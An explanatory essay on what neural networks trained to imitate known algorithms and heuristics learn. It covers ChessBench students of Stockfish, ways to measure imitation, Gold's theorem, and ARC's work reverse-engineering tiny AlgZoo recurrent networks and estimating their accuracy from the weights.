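# What neural networks trained to imitate algorithms and heuristics reveal about the rules they learn

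## What does it mean to train a network on the outputs of a known procedure?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, a program compares the function's outputs with a collection of examples and changes the numbers a little at a time until the two mostly agree. The examples usually come from the world, such as captioned photographs or pages of text, but another procedure can also generate them. For example, a programmer can write a routine that sorts lists, run it on a million random lists, and train a network on the results. The routine is then the *teacher*, a known, hand-designed procedure whose outputs serve as training labels. The network that learns to reproduce those outputs is the *student network*.

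Training produces a network, the student, that does nearly the same job as the procedure it imitates, the teacher. People wrote the teacher and can explain every line of it, but the student is a block of numbers that nobody chose individually. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand what it produces. They do not know the student's *mechanism*, the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output. The mechanism may or may not resemble the teacher's method, and reading the teacher's source code is not enough to tell.

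### Teachers and training signals

Some teachers are exact algorithms, which give the right answer on every valid input. Examples include sorting and modular addition. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock.

Other teachers are heuristics, rules that give good answers often but not always. A famous example is the evaluation function that the chess engine Stockfish used for years to judge positions. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, it computed a value from chess concepts that experts had coded by hand and tuned in test games. A formula of this sort adds points for each piece and for active pieces, and subtracts points for an exposed king. It works well in quiet positions, but it counts a queen sacrifice as a large loss even when checkmate follows two moves later.

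Engines get around that weakness by searching. The program plays out moves and replies in memory, applies the evaluation to the position at the end of each line, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. The engine's chosen move therefore depends on a great many evaluations, and a network trained to reproduce that move is learning to imitate the result of a search.

Real cases mix these types. When Stockfish added a neural network in August 2020, its developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth", so the labels reflected some looking ahead as well as the experts' hand-written formula. The engine then played more than 80 Elo points stronger than it did with the formula. Stockfish dropped the formula entirely in version 16.1, in 2024. By version 19, in 2026, its developers were training it on hundreds of billions of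 positions scored by a network from a rival engine, Leela. This teacher is itself a network, so researchers can no longer explain the student by reading the teacher's rules.

A student network may be trained on only its teacher's final answers, such as a sorted list or a chess engine's move. It may also be trained on scores, which hold more information because they show how much better one option is than another. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried both on chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish 16 assess positions from ten million human games, then trained each network to predict the value of the position, the value of each legal move, or the move the engine rated best. The values were estimated chances of winning, which a standard formula calculates from Stockfish's scores in hundredths of a pawn. A one-pawn advantage comes to about 59%.

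The richest training signal is a record of the teacher's intermediate steps. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) provides such records for 30 textbook algorithms. Each example has an input, an output and a series of "hints", which are snapshots of the algorithm's internal state as it runs. For a sorting algorithm, the hints show the list at intermediate stages of the sort. A network trained on the hints has to reproduce these intermediate states as well as the final output.

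### The parts of a network, on one small task

*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes one trained to find the position of the second-largest of three numbers. For 0.3, 1.2 and −0.5, the correct answer is "first", because 0.3 comes first and only 1.2 is larger. The network has 32 adjustable parameters and gets the position right 98.5% of the time.

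The basic unit is the *neuron*, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and outputs one number, its *activation*. Training adjusts the weights. In this network each neuron also applies a rule called *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which outputs zero if the sum is negative and otherwise leaves the sum unchanged. Without ReLU the network could only add and scale its inputs, which is not enough to pick out the second-largest of three numbers.

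Suppose one neuron holds the first number, 0.3, and another receives the second number with weight +1 and the held value with weight −1. If the second number is 1.2, the sum is 0.9, and the neuron outputs 0.9. If the second number is −0.5, the sum is −0.8, and the neuron outputs zero. Its activation is positive exactly when the second number is larger than the first, and it then equals the difference between them. So a neuron can do something like a comparison without an explicit instruction to compare. These weights are invented, and the weights in trained networks are seldom so tidy.

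Neurons that work at the same stage form a *layer*, and the activations of a layer, written out in order, form a vector. ARC's network has one layer of four neurons and uses it repeatedly, which makes it a *recurrent network*: it reads the numbers one at a time and carries its activations forward from each step to the next. If h is the vector of four activations and x the number that has just arrived, the update is

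new h = ReLU(W·h + u·x)

where h starts as four zeros, W is a table of 16 weights from the four neurons to the four neurons, and u is a list of four weights from the input. After the third number a last table, V, with 12 weights, turns the activations into three output scores, one for each position. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. Sixteen, four and twelve make the 32 numbers, and there is nothing else in the network.

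The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues and current language models are *transformers*, which take in the whole sequence at once. They move information between positions by *attention*. For each position, the network scores how relevant every other position is, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on the weighted average of the other positions' contents. A unit that does this is called an attention head. On the three-number task, a head could give most of the weight to the position of 1.2 when passing information to the position of 0.3, so that later neurons can compare the two numbers there.

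Training needs a measure of error, called the *loss*. For ARC's task, the training program turns the three scores into probabilities (raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the total) and takes the negative logarithm of the probability at the correct position. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the loss is 0.41 if the first position is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The program then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many examples.

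The loss depends only on the three output scores and the right answer, not on how the network computed the scores. ARC's training also slightly favoured small weights, which may have made some solutions more likely than others but did not require any particular one.

### Function, algorithm and weights

Researchers often borrow a scheme from the study of vision to specify what is and isn't known about a student network. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register as an example.

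The top level is the function, which covers what the cash register computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The register adds, which is appropriate because shoppers expect, for instance, that the order of the goods on the counter doesn't change the bill. The next level is the algorithm, together with the way it represents its inputs and outputs. The register might hold decimal digits and add from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. The bottom level is the implementation, the physical parts that execute the algorithm. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register, but with a different implementation.

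Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* describes four levels, because it splits the bottom level into the mechanisms that an algorithm uses and the hardware that realises them. In a neural network, the weights and activations correspond to the mechanisms, and the computer chip is the hardware. Interpretability researchers care about the weights, and the same weights can run on different chips.

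Sorting shows that different algorithms can compute the same function. Bubble sort goes through the list comparing neighbours, swaps any that are in the wrong order, and then repeats the process. Given 4, 2, 3, 1, it produces 2, 3, 1, 4 after one pass, 2, 1, 3, 4 after the next, and then 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half to get 2, 4 and 1, 3, and merges them into 1, 2, 3, 4 by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Bubble sort needs six comparisons for this list, and merge sort needs five. For a thousand items, bubble sort may need almost half a million, and merge sort fewer than nine thousand. Yet the two methods produce identical outputs for every list.

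If a student network is trained only on final answers, bubble sort and merge sort produce identical training sets from the same lists. The data therefore can't push the student towards either method, and the fact that bubble sort produced the labels is not evidence that the student learned bubble sort. The training sets would differ only if they included the steps each algorithm took.

Several procedures also solve the second-largest task correctly. One can sort the three numbers and take the middle one, go through them once while tracking the largest and second-largest so far, or compare every pair and pick the number that is larger in exactly one of its two comparisons. The student could use any of these, or some blend of approximations that no programmer would write down.

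We can describe the top and bottom levels of a student network fairly well. At the top is the training objective, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes as the part of the system that people understand well, because they define it explicitly. The student's own function only approximates the target, so a network that is right 98.5% of the time computes something slightly different from "second-largest". At the bottom, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) observes that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since anyone with the weights can account for each output as a chain of multiplications and additions. Although that account is complete, it gives almost no understanding.

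The middle level, the network's representation and algorithm, is missing. One could call the activations the representation and all the arithmetic the algorithm, but Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, rightly dismiss this as trivial because it doesn't explain what the activations stand for. A proper answer would name the quantities the network tracks and the operations it performs on them. The answer can be surprising. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, which a person might do by adding and carrying. The transformer used a method based on Fourier transforms, which involve waves of different frequencies, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

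Behaviour gives some evidence about the middle level. Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways under strain. For example, if bubble sort is stopped after one pass, the largest number is already at the end of the list, whereas merge sort stopped halfway leaves two sorted halves. Ku and colleagues report a case involving GPT-4, a 2023 language model trained to predict text. When researchers asked it to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. A program that counts would do about equally well on both. Errors like these can rule out an algorithm, but they are much weaker evidence of which one is in use.

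### What a known teacher gives the investigator

The most obvious benefit is that the procedure supplies the training data. Veličković and colleagues can generate their examples for all 30 algorithms in about an hour. They can also choose the inputs, including lists longer than any in the training set or awkward cases that rarely occur at random. Labeling chess moves takes more computation, though it needs no human annotator. A single Stockfish process would have taken about 8,864 days to produce the 15 billion move values that Ruoss and colleagues collected.

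An exact algorithm also guarantees that the labels are correct. Veličković and colleagues left out NP-hard problems because they wanted to generate correct answers reliably, even for large inputs. Labels from a heuristic or a time-limited search can be wrong. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish a twentieth of a second per move, so a network whose move differs from Stockfish's has failed to imitate the engine but may occasionally have chosen a better move.

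The teacher's code also lists quantities to look for in the network, such as the runner-up so far, the pair of neighbours under comparison, or the safety of the king. Each is a candidate for a *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. Someone investigating an image classifier has to guess at such a list. But the network may use features that aren't on the teacher's list. Someone who searched the modular-addition network only for carried digits would have missed the waves it uses.

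None of this includes the student's mechanism, which researchers have to recover from the trained network. In *visualisation*, they plot weights or activations, or gather the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, and look for a pattern. In *probing*, they train a small extra model to predict a chosen concept, such as king safety, from the network's activations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, class both methods as observation because they leave the network unchanged. In an *intervention*, researchers change something inside the network and record the effect on the output. In *program extraction*, they try to produce readable code that gives the same answers as the network, ideally by the same steps.

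## How good is the imitation, and what does a high score leave open?

The obvious way to check a student is to compare its answers with the teacher's on inputs outside the training data. The chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues are a good first case because the teacher is very strong and Ruoss and colleagues measured the imitation in several ways.

### The ChessBench experiment

Ruoss and colleagues released their dataset, ChessBench, in 2024. It contains about 530 million positions from ten million Lichess games, with 15.3 billion move values that Stockfish 16 computed at 50 milliseconds each. The three main students learned from these move values and have 9, 136 and 270 million parameters.

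To choose a move, a program lists the legal moves, usually about 30, and runs the network once for each. The network takes in the position and one move, and outputs probabilities for 128 equal bands of winning chances between 0% and 100%. The program averages these into an expected winning chance for each move and plays the move with the highest. It never plays out the replies, so any looking ahead must happen inside the network's layers.

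The largest student solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles and the teacher solved 99.8%, so the student failed about 460 and the teacher about 20. In a tournament between engines, the student's Elo rating was 2299 and the teacher's was 2711. With that gap, the teacher should score about 91% of the available points in games against the student. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that a perfect copy of Stockfish was "still beyond reach".

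Others have since built stronger networks that play without search. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, built one that matched the 270-million-parameter student with about a thirtieth of the computation, mainly because it better represents how squares relate to each other. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built one that solved 97.2% of the ChessBench puzzles, against 94.2% for the older network in the same test. It reached 2466 Elo, with the older network's rating fixed at its published 2299. They think the puzzle set is nearly exhausted as a test. But their training data came from the searches of the rival engine Leela, so their network plays better than the 2024 student but isn't a closer copy of Stockfish.

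The 2024 student also has a much higher rating of 2895, from fast games against humans on Lichess. It reached only 2299 when it played mostly bots, which matches its tournament figure because Ruoss and colleagues fixed the tournament scale to the bot rating. An Elo rating describes results against a particular pool of opponents, and humans and bots on Lichess seldom play each other, so the two scores may not be comparable. Ruoss and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the gap. The student makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably. Humans also tend to resign lost positions, whereas bots play on, and the student was bad at finishing games. Its training labels gave every forced checkmate the value 100%, so it could not tell a mate in three from a mate in five and sometimes drifted between plans. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish pick the move when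 the student's top five all looked completely winning.

Nobody has worked out how much each reason contributes. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested the networks in slow games. Even the students' ranking depends on the opponent. In 1,000-game matches against a weakened Stockfish for *CHSM8* (2026), a project on chess networks that follow style instructions, the 136-million-parameter student rated 2584 and the 270-million-parameter student 2505.

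The training data contains 14.7% of the test positions, so a student could answer those from memory. The test games come from a different month, but all games begin from the same position and many follow popular openings. Ruoss and colleagues kept the repeats because removing them would have made the test set unlike real play. Memory can't explain the puzzle score, though, since only 1.33% of the puzzles start from a position in the training data. The student must have learned something that carries over to new positions, but that could be a huge stock of local patterns and nothing like Stockfish's procedure.

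### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is how often the student and the teacher choose the same move. It counts every disagreement equally, whether the student's move is almost as good as the teacher's or loses the queen. When several moves tie for best, the teacher's choice among them is arbitrary, and the student can be marked wrong for choosing another.

Kendall's tau compares the whole ranking of the legal moves. For every pair of moves, one checks whether student and teacher put them in the same order:

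tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the teacher ranks four moves A, B, C, D. A student that ranks them B, A, C, D gets five of the six pairs right, for a tau of 0.67, but plays the wrong move. Another student that ranks them A, D, C, B gets only three pairs right, for a tau of 0, but plays the right move. So a student can have a high tau and still play the wrong move, or a low tau only because it misorders moves that nobody would play.

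The third measure, whole-puzzle accuracy, counts a puzzle as solved only if the student finds every move of the solution. Ruoss and colleagues report all three for small students that they trained on labels from one million games:

| Training labels | Same best move | Kendall's tau | Whole puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 63.0% | 0.259 | 83.3% |
| Value of the position | 58.5% | 0.215 | 77.5% |
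| Best move only | 56.7% | 0.116 | 65.7% |

The last two students look almost equally good by the first measure. By the others they are far apart, and in a tournament between students of the three types, the one that had learned position values rated 257 points above the one that had learned best moves. (The top row has an unfair advantage, because a million games yield about 30 times as many move values as positions.)

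Puzzles are also a limited test of playing strength, because each one contains a winning tactic and most positions in a game do not. Miłosz and colleagues took a strong network from the Leela project and trained it further on puzzle solutions alone. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.85% to 96.80%, but its rating fell by about 258 points. Against the original network, it won 169 games, drew 101 and lost 730.

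All these measures except the game results also judge the network against its teacher or a fixed solution, and the teacher can be wrong. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela set up a fortress, a defensive formation that the stronger side cannot break. Their network gave a draw a 76% chance. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own side as winning. The game ended in a draw, so a network that imitated Stockfish perfectly would have made the same mistake.

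### Where the imitation breaks

One failure follows from the student's input. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times. The student receives the current board and a few details such as castling rights, but no earlier positions. Its input can be nearly identical whether a position is occurring for the first or third time, with nothing to show the repetition, so no amount of training on such inputs would teach it the rule. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that marks a move as a draw if it would complete a repetition, but the student still can't anticipate one.

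Other failures appear under distribution shift, when the test inputs differ in kind from the training inputs. Chess960 keeps the rules of chess but shuffles the starting back rank, which makes memorised openings useless. The nine-million-parameter student had a Lichess rating of 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) studied such failures by training a 270-million-parameter student model on ChessBench's best moves. They removed positions with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, from the training data and did not restrict the model to legal moves. Its moves were legal in every ordinary test position, in 96% of Chess960 starting positions, and in 90% of positions with up to 15 white knights. Its agreement with Stockfish's best move dropped much further,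 from 56.3% on ordinary positions to 22.7% on Chess960 starts and 2% on the boards full of knights.

The middle figure overstates the damage, since a starting position offers many moves of about equal value. Whole games are a fairer test. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the student came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, however, its ratings in the two variants were similar (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human opponents also rely on memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces hurts both sides, whereas Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start.

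If that is right, the tournament result is evidence about the student's method. A student that had learned Stockfish's search should have done as well against Stockfish after the pieces were rearranged as it did before. This one seems to have learned a fairly general rule for how pieces move, and a rule for judging positions that depends more on the positions it trained on. We can't tell from the tests what either rule is.

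### Why examples do not settle the rule

Training on move values left open how the students would rate illegal moves, because Stockfish gives those moves no value and the training data included none. When Ruoss and colleagues let one such student choose from all 1,968 moves in its vocabulary, the move it rated highest was legal in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions. This never shows in a game, because a program gives the student only legal moves to choose from.

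As a smaller example, suppose a teacher sorts lists, and the training data include every ordering of up to four different numbers. The rules "sort the list" and "make three bubble-sort passes and stop" both fit all 33 orderings. Each pass moves a number one place forward if there are larger ones in front of it. In a list of at most four numbers, no number has more than three larger ones in front of it, so three passes are always enough.

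The two rules give different results on 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. The first pass gives 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, the second gives 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, and the third gives 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. The shortcut stops there, with the list still unsorted. A network could plausibly learn this shortcut, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can do only a limited number of steps in a row.

A few random tests on longer lists might also miss the shortcut. With five numbers, it fails only when the smallest is last, so it sorts 80% of lists. For n numbers, where n is at least four, it sorts 24 × 4ⁿ⁻⁴ of the n! orderings, which is 53% at six numbers and under 3% at ten. Training on longer lists only moves the problem to lists longer still, because a network trained on lists of a hundred could learn to always make 99 passes, which is enough to sort every list of that length.

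The Neural GPU, a 2015 network that learned binary arithmetic, is a similar case. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion recount in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) that it succeeded on random numbers a hundred times longer than those in its training data. In later tests, it failed on sums with long chains of carries, which random numbers seldom produce.

### Gold's theorem

Gold (1967), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, studied a very general form of learning from examples. A learner receives input-output pairs from an unknown function, one at a time, in a sequence that eventually includes every input. After each pair, it names a program. It *identifies the function in the limit* if, from some point on, it always names the same program and that program gives the correct output for every input. The learner doesn't have to know when it has reached that point.

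The learner eventually settles on whichever of the sorting rules produced the examples. It guesses "sort the list" until an example contradicts that rule. Then it tries one pass, two passes and so on, always choosing the first rule that fits every example so far. But while its guess is "sort the list", it can never be sure that the next example won't contradict it.

Gold proved that no learner can do this for all *recursive functions*, the functions that some program can compute for every input. According to Papazov and colleagues, the result holds even if the learner chooses which inputs to ask about.

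The difficulty arises partly because the learner has no complete list of candidates to work through. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) gives the classic argument. Suppose a program could list all the recursive functions. Define a new function whose value at x is one more than the xth listed function's value at x. This function is computable but differs from every function on the list. The argument alone doesn't prove Gold's theorem, because some classes without such a list are easy to learn. In one such class from the paper, each function's value at 0 is the number of a program that computes the function, so the learner can identify the function from that value alone.

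For any given learner, a standard proof constructs a function that the learner fails to identify. The examples seen so far always fit both a function that continues with zeros forever and one that continues with ones. The learner's current guess can't be right for both, so a learner that can identify every recursive function must eventually change its guess on at least one of them. The construction runs the learner on both continuations until that happens, keeps the examples that caused the change, and repeats. The resulting function is computable, but the learner never stops changing its guess about it.

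The theorem rules out a training method that recovers every possible teacher from final answers alone. It does not show that any particular student has failed. For example, a learner that always answers "merge sort" is correct whenever the teacher sorts. The obstacle also disappears when there are only finitely many candidates. A network of fixed size, with weights of limited precision, can compute only finitely many functions, and the ChessBench student has only finitely many possible inputs. That student's difficulty is practical, since chess has vastly more positions than the 530 million in the dataset. Better data can also help. Papazov and colleagues cite a proof that records of a teacher's actions, unlike its final answers, are enough to identify any computable function in the limit.

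Gold's standard is also stricter than most users of a network need. Shafer's course notes, *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021), present the standard's limitations as a motivation for the "probably approximately correct" model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1980s. In that model, a learner only has to find, with high probability, a rule that is seldom wrong on inputs from the same source as its examples. A high test score is evidence of this kind of success, but it doesn't guarantee success on Chess960 or longer lists, which come from a different source.

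Even success by Gold's standard would not identify the mechanism, because any correct program counts, whether it uses bubble sort or merge sort. Gold's learner sees only examples, but someone studying a trained network also has its weights, which determine its output on every input, including untested ones.

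## Why is even a very small network hard to read?

Nobody can read the rules of chess networks off their millions of weights, but much smaller networks are hard to read too. AlgZoo, which ARC published in January 2026, is a set of networks with only 8 to 1,408 parameters, meant as test cases for researchers who hope to understand networks completely. ARC more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but most of a 432-parameter network is still unexplained despite ARC's substantial work on it.

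Both networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list, as does a still smaller one with ten parameters. All three share the recurrent design already described for the 32-parameter network, in which each new number x updates the activations by the rule

new h = ReLU(W·h + u·x)

With d neurons and a list of n numbers, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, W contains d² weights, u contains d and the output table V contains n × d. ARC measured accuracy on random numbers from the standard bell curve, which is centred on zero. It also built a version of each network by hand, choosing the weights itself:

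| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of handmade version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

### Ten parameters and six cases

When a list has only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The handmade network finds it with two neurons, A and B. After both numbers have arrived, A holds x₁ − x₀ and B holds x₀ − x₁, each replaced by zero if negative. The active neuron shows which number is smaller, and V turns this into scores.

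ARC first rescaled the trained network's neurons so that it could compare the network with this design. Doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's answers unchanged, because ReLU doubles its output when its input doubles. After rescaling, the trained weights have the same signs as the handmade ones but not quite the same sizes, so A and B hold slightly distorted differences.

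The distortion depends on which neurons are active. Each ReLU acts as a switch that either passes its sum on or outputs zero. As long as no switch changes, the network only multiplies and adds, and the gap between its two scores is

gap = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are fixed positive numbers. The answer is right if the gap is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. Two neurons over two steps make four switches and at most 16 combinations, of which six occur. On a graph of x₀ against x₁, each of the six is a wedge with its tip at the origin, and each has its own a₀ and a₁.

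In four of the wedges, a₀ and a₁ can be quite unequal without causing any errors. In one of them, x₀ is positive, x₁ is well above it, and a₁ is larger than a₀, so the gap must be negative. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes from one position to the other. The network's answer changes where a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, so it is accurate only if the two coefficients are almost equal. They agree to about one part in 2,048.

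The network gives wrong answers in two thin slivers between the true line and its own line, one in each wedge, with angles of about 1/4,096 of a radian each. Bell-curve inputs are equally likely to fall in any direction from the origin, so the chance of landing in a sliver is their combined angle, about 1/2,048 of a radian, divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000. That is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network.

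The 32-parameter network has 12 switches, which allow up to 4,096 combinations. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to replace several calculations with one. It is less sure that it fully understands this network. The same approach is hopeless for the 432-parameter network, where 16 neurons over ten steps make 160 switches, which allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Most of those combinations can't occur, but the number that do occur still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

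### A running maximum inside the 432-parameter network

ARC therefore looked for features in the activations. The neurons are numbered from 0 to 15, and neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. If n₂ and n₄ are their activations and x is the number that has just arrived, then rounding the weights gives

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Suppose the list begins 3, 5, 1. Both neurons start at zero. After the 3, neuron 2 holds 0 and neuron 4 holds 3. After the 5, neuron 2 holds 3, the previous sum of the two neurons, and neuron 4 holds 2, the amount by which 5 exceeds that sum. After the 1, neuron 2 holds the previous sum, 5, and neuron 4 holds 0 because 1 does not exceed it. The sums are 3, 5 and 5, the largest number so far at each step.

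This works for any list. If the old total is s, the new total is s + ReLU(x − s), which equals x when x is larger than s and s otherwise. (If every number so far is negative, the total stays at zero, but for ten random numbers that happens only about once in a thousand lists.)

Neuron 2 on its own is one step behind. It holds the maximum as it stood before the latest number, and neurons 6 and 7 make use of the delay:

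new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

The activations on the right are the old ones, from before x arrived. When the 1 arrives in the example, the old pair is (3, 2), so neuron 6 becomes 3 − 1 = 2 and neuron 7 becomes 5 − 1 = 4. Adding back the latest number gives 3 and 5. The 5 is the maximum of the whole list so far, and the 3 is the maximum with the previous number left out.

Neuron 1 combines all four:

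new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

If the fourth number is 2, this gives 5 + 0 + 2 − 4 − 2 = 1. Adding back the 2 gives 3, which is the maximum of the four numbers when the 5, now two places back, is left out. The difference n₆ − n₇ is the change in the maximum when that number is left out, so adding this difference to the running maximum gives the new "leave-one-out" maximum.

| Number just read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
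|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Leave-one-out maxima are useful for this task because leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest. ARC's handmade 22-neuron network computes all ten leave-one-out maxima, one for each position in the list.

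ARC could not interpret much of the network beyond these five neurons. Most of the other 11 have substantial connections to many neurons, so no small, nearly isolated group remains to analyze next. The trained network is also too small to contain a complete copy of the 22-neuron design, and ARC could not match most of its neurons to parts of that design. The network may compute some of the leave-one-out maxima in a compressed form, or it may do something else.

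The equations above are also approximate, because they round weights that are only close to 1, −1 and 0. Neuron 1 depends on four other neurons whose descriptions already contain these errors. ARC has not accounted for the errors, which get larger as the neurons get more complicated. The equations give a good idea of what five neurons do, but they don't explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 80% or 99%.

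### Estimating accuracy without running the network

For ARC, explaining a network's performance means deducing an estimate of that performance from the weights. ARC calls this a *mechanistic estimate*, and the calculation for the ten-parameter network is one example. The alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network whose average output is 0 according to a rough analysis, but which outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Sampling gives an estimated average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator may change its estimate only for those hundred inputs, and must keep the original estimate for the rest until it finds something in the network's structure that explains the result.

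A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. Without examining any weights, one could estimate that a network choosing among ten positions has an accuracy of 10%. ARC therefore compares the error of an estimate with the error of sampling that uses the same amount of computation. This comparison is demanding for the 432-parameter network, because a thousand runs, at about 2,900 multiplications each, typically give its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that used three million multiplications would have to do at least as well on average over many similar networks, since one good estimate could be luck.

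ARC beat sampling on the ten-parameter network, using a few operations where a sampler would need tens of thousands of runs. It roughly matched sampling on the 32-parameter network. ARC would consider matching sampling on the 432-parameter network a major breakthrough, and has set this as a public challenge.

ARC conjectures that such an estimate always exists if the estimator is also given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, no longer than roughly the size of the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a paper from ARC, notes that this is a bold conjecture. If it is true, one could, for example, estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules of chess and the networks' strategies, without playing any games.

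### Counting bits of surprise

ARC's other test asks how much of the network's behaviour still looks like a coincidence once the explanation is in hand. One bit of surprise is a fact that had an even chance of being otherwise, and ten bits is a coincidence of about 1 in 1,000. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) gives the rule:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

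The article applies the rule to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output could equally have been true or false, so the total is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs. Including this fact in the explanation adds one bit, since the gate could have been an AND, but reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits.

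The bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always true and the final OR always outputs "true". This explains the circuit completely, and checking it takes 23 bits: one for the final gate, 15 for the matching pattern of NOT gates and seven for the paired AND and OR gates.

The total for the ten-parameter network is about 40 bits. ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four weights in W was larger or smaller than 1 (14 bits). It also checked which coefficient was larger in each of the four harmless wedges (4 bits) and that the coefficients in each of the other two wedges agreed to one part in 2,048 (22 bits).

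An explanation counts as full understanding if its total in bits is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. If only one random setting in 2⁴⁰ would perform as well, training supplied 40 bits of selection. ARC thinks 40 is plausible here, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, but it has not measured the figure. The count also depends on what one treats as random. For example, the OR gate adds one bit only if AND and OR were equally likely beforehand.

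By this test, a list of cases can be a good explanation of one network and a bad one of another. Checking every wedge took few bits for the smallest network. For a much deeper network, the checks would take far more bits than the weights occupy, and training cannot have applied more selection than that. (At 32 bits per weight, 432 weights occupy 13,824 bits.) So a shorter explanation should exist, even if nobody knows how to find it.

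### Is this standard too strict?

One could object that finding the running maximum is a kind of understanding even if it doesn't produce an accuracy figure, just as a biologist can know what a heart valve does without being able to predict the pulse.

That is fair about the five neurons, but a correct account of them can still leave out whatever determines most of the network's answers. An accuracy estimate would reveal the omission.

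Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raises a deeper problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). Some facts have no explanation worth looking for, such as a language model learning that "Obama" often follows "Barack". To explain a whole network, we would have to accept some facts like this as given and derive others, and Matolcsi knows of no way to decide which to accept.

In a 2026 reply in the comments on the same post, ARC said that an explanation can take facts about the outside world, such as which names people write, from the data, but must account for everything the network computes from them. ARC was once willing to accept some facts about chess, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, without deriving them. It now holds that one should be able to deduce how much losing a queen hurts a given network against a given opponent, more accurately than one could estimate it by playing out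 games.

This answers the objection for AlgZoo, whose inputs come from a known bell curve and contain no facts about the world. It does so only partly for the ChessBench students, because their training positions come from human games and reflect people's taste in openings. It also clarifies the goal, but doesn't make it easier to reach. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding the explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena.

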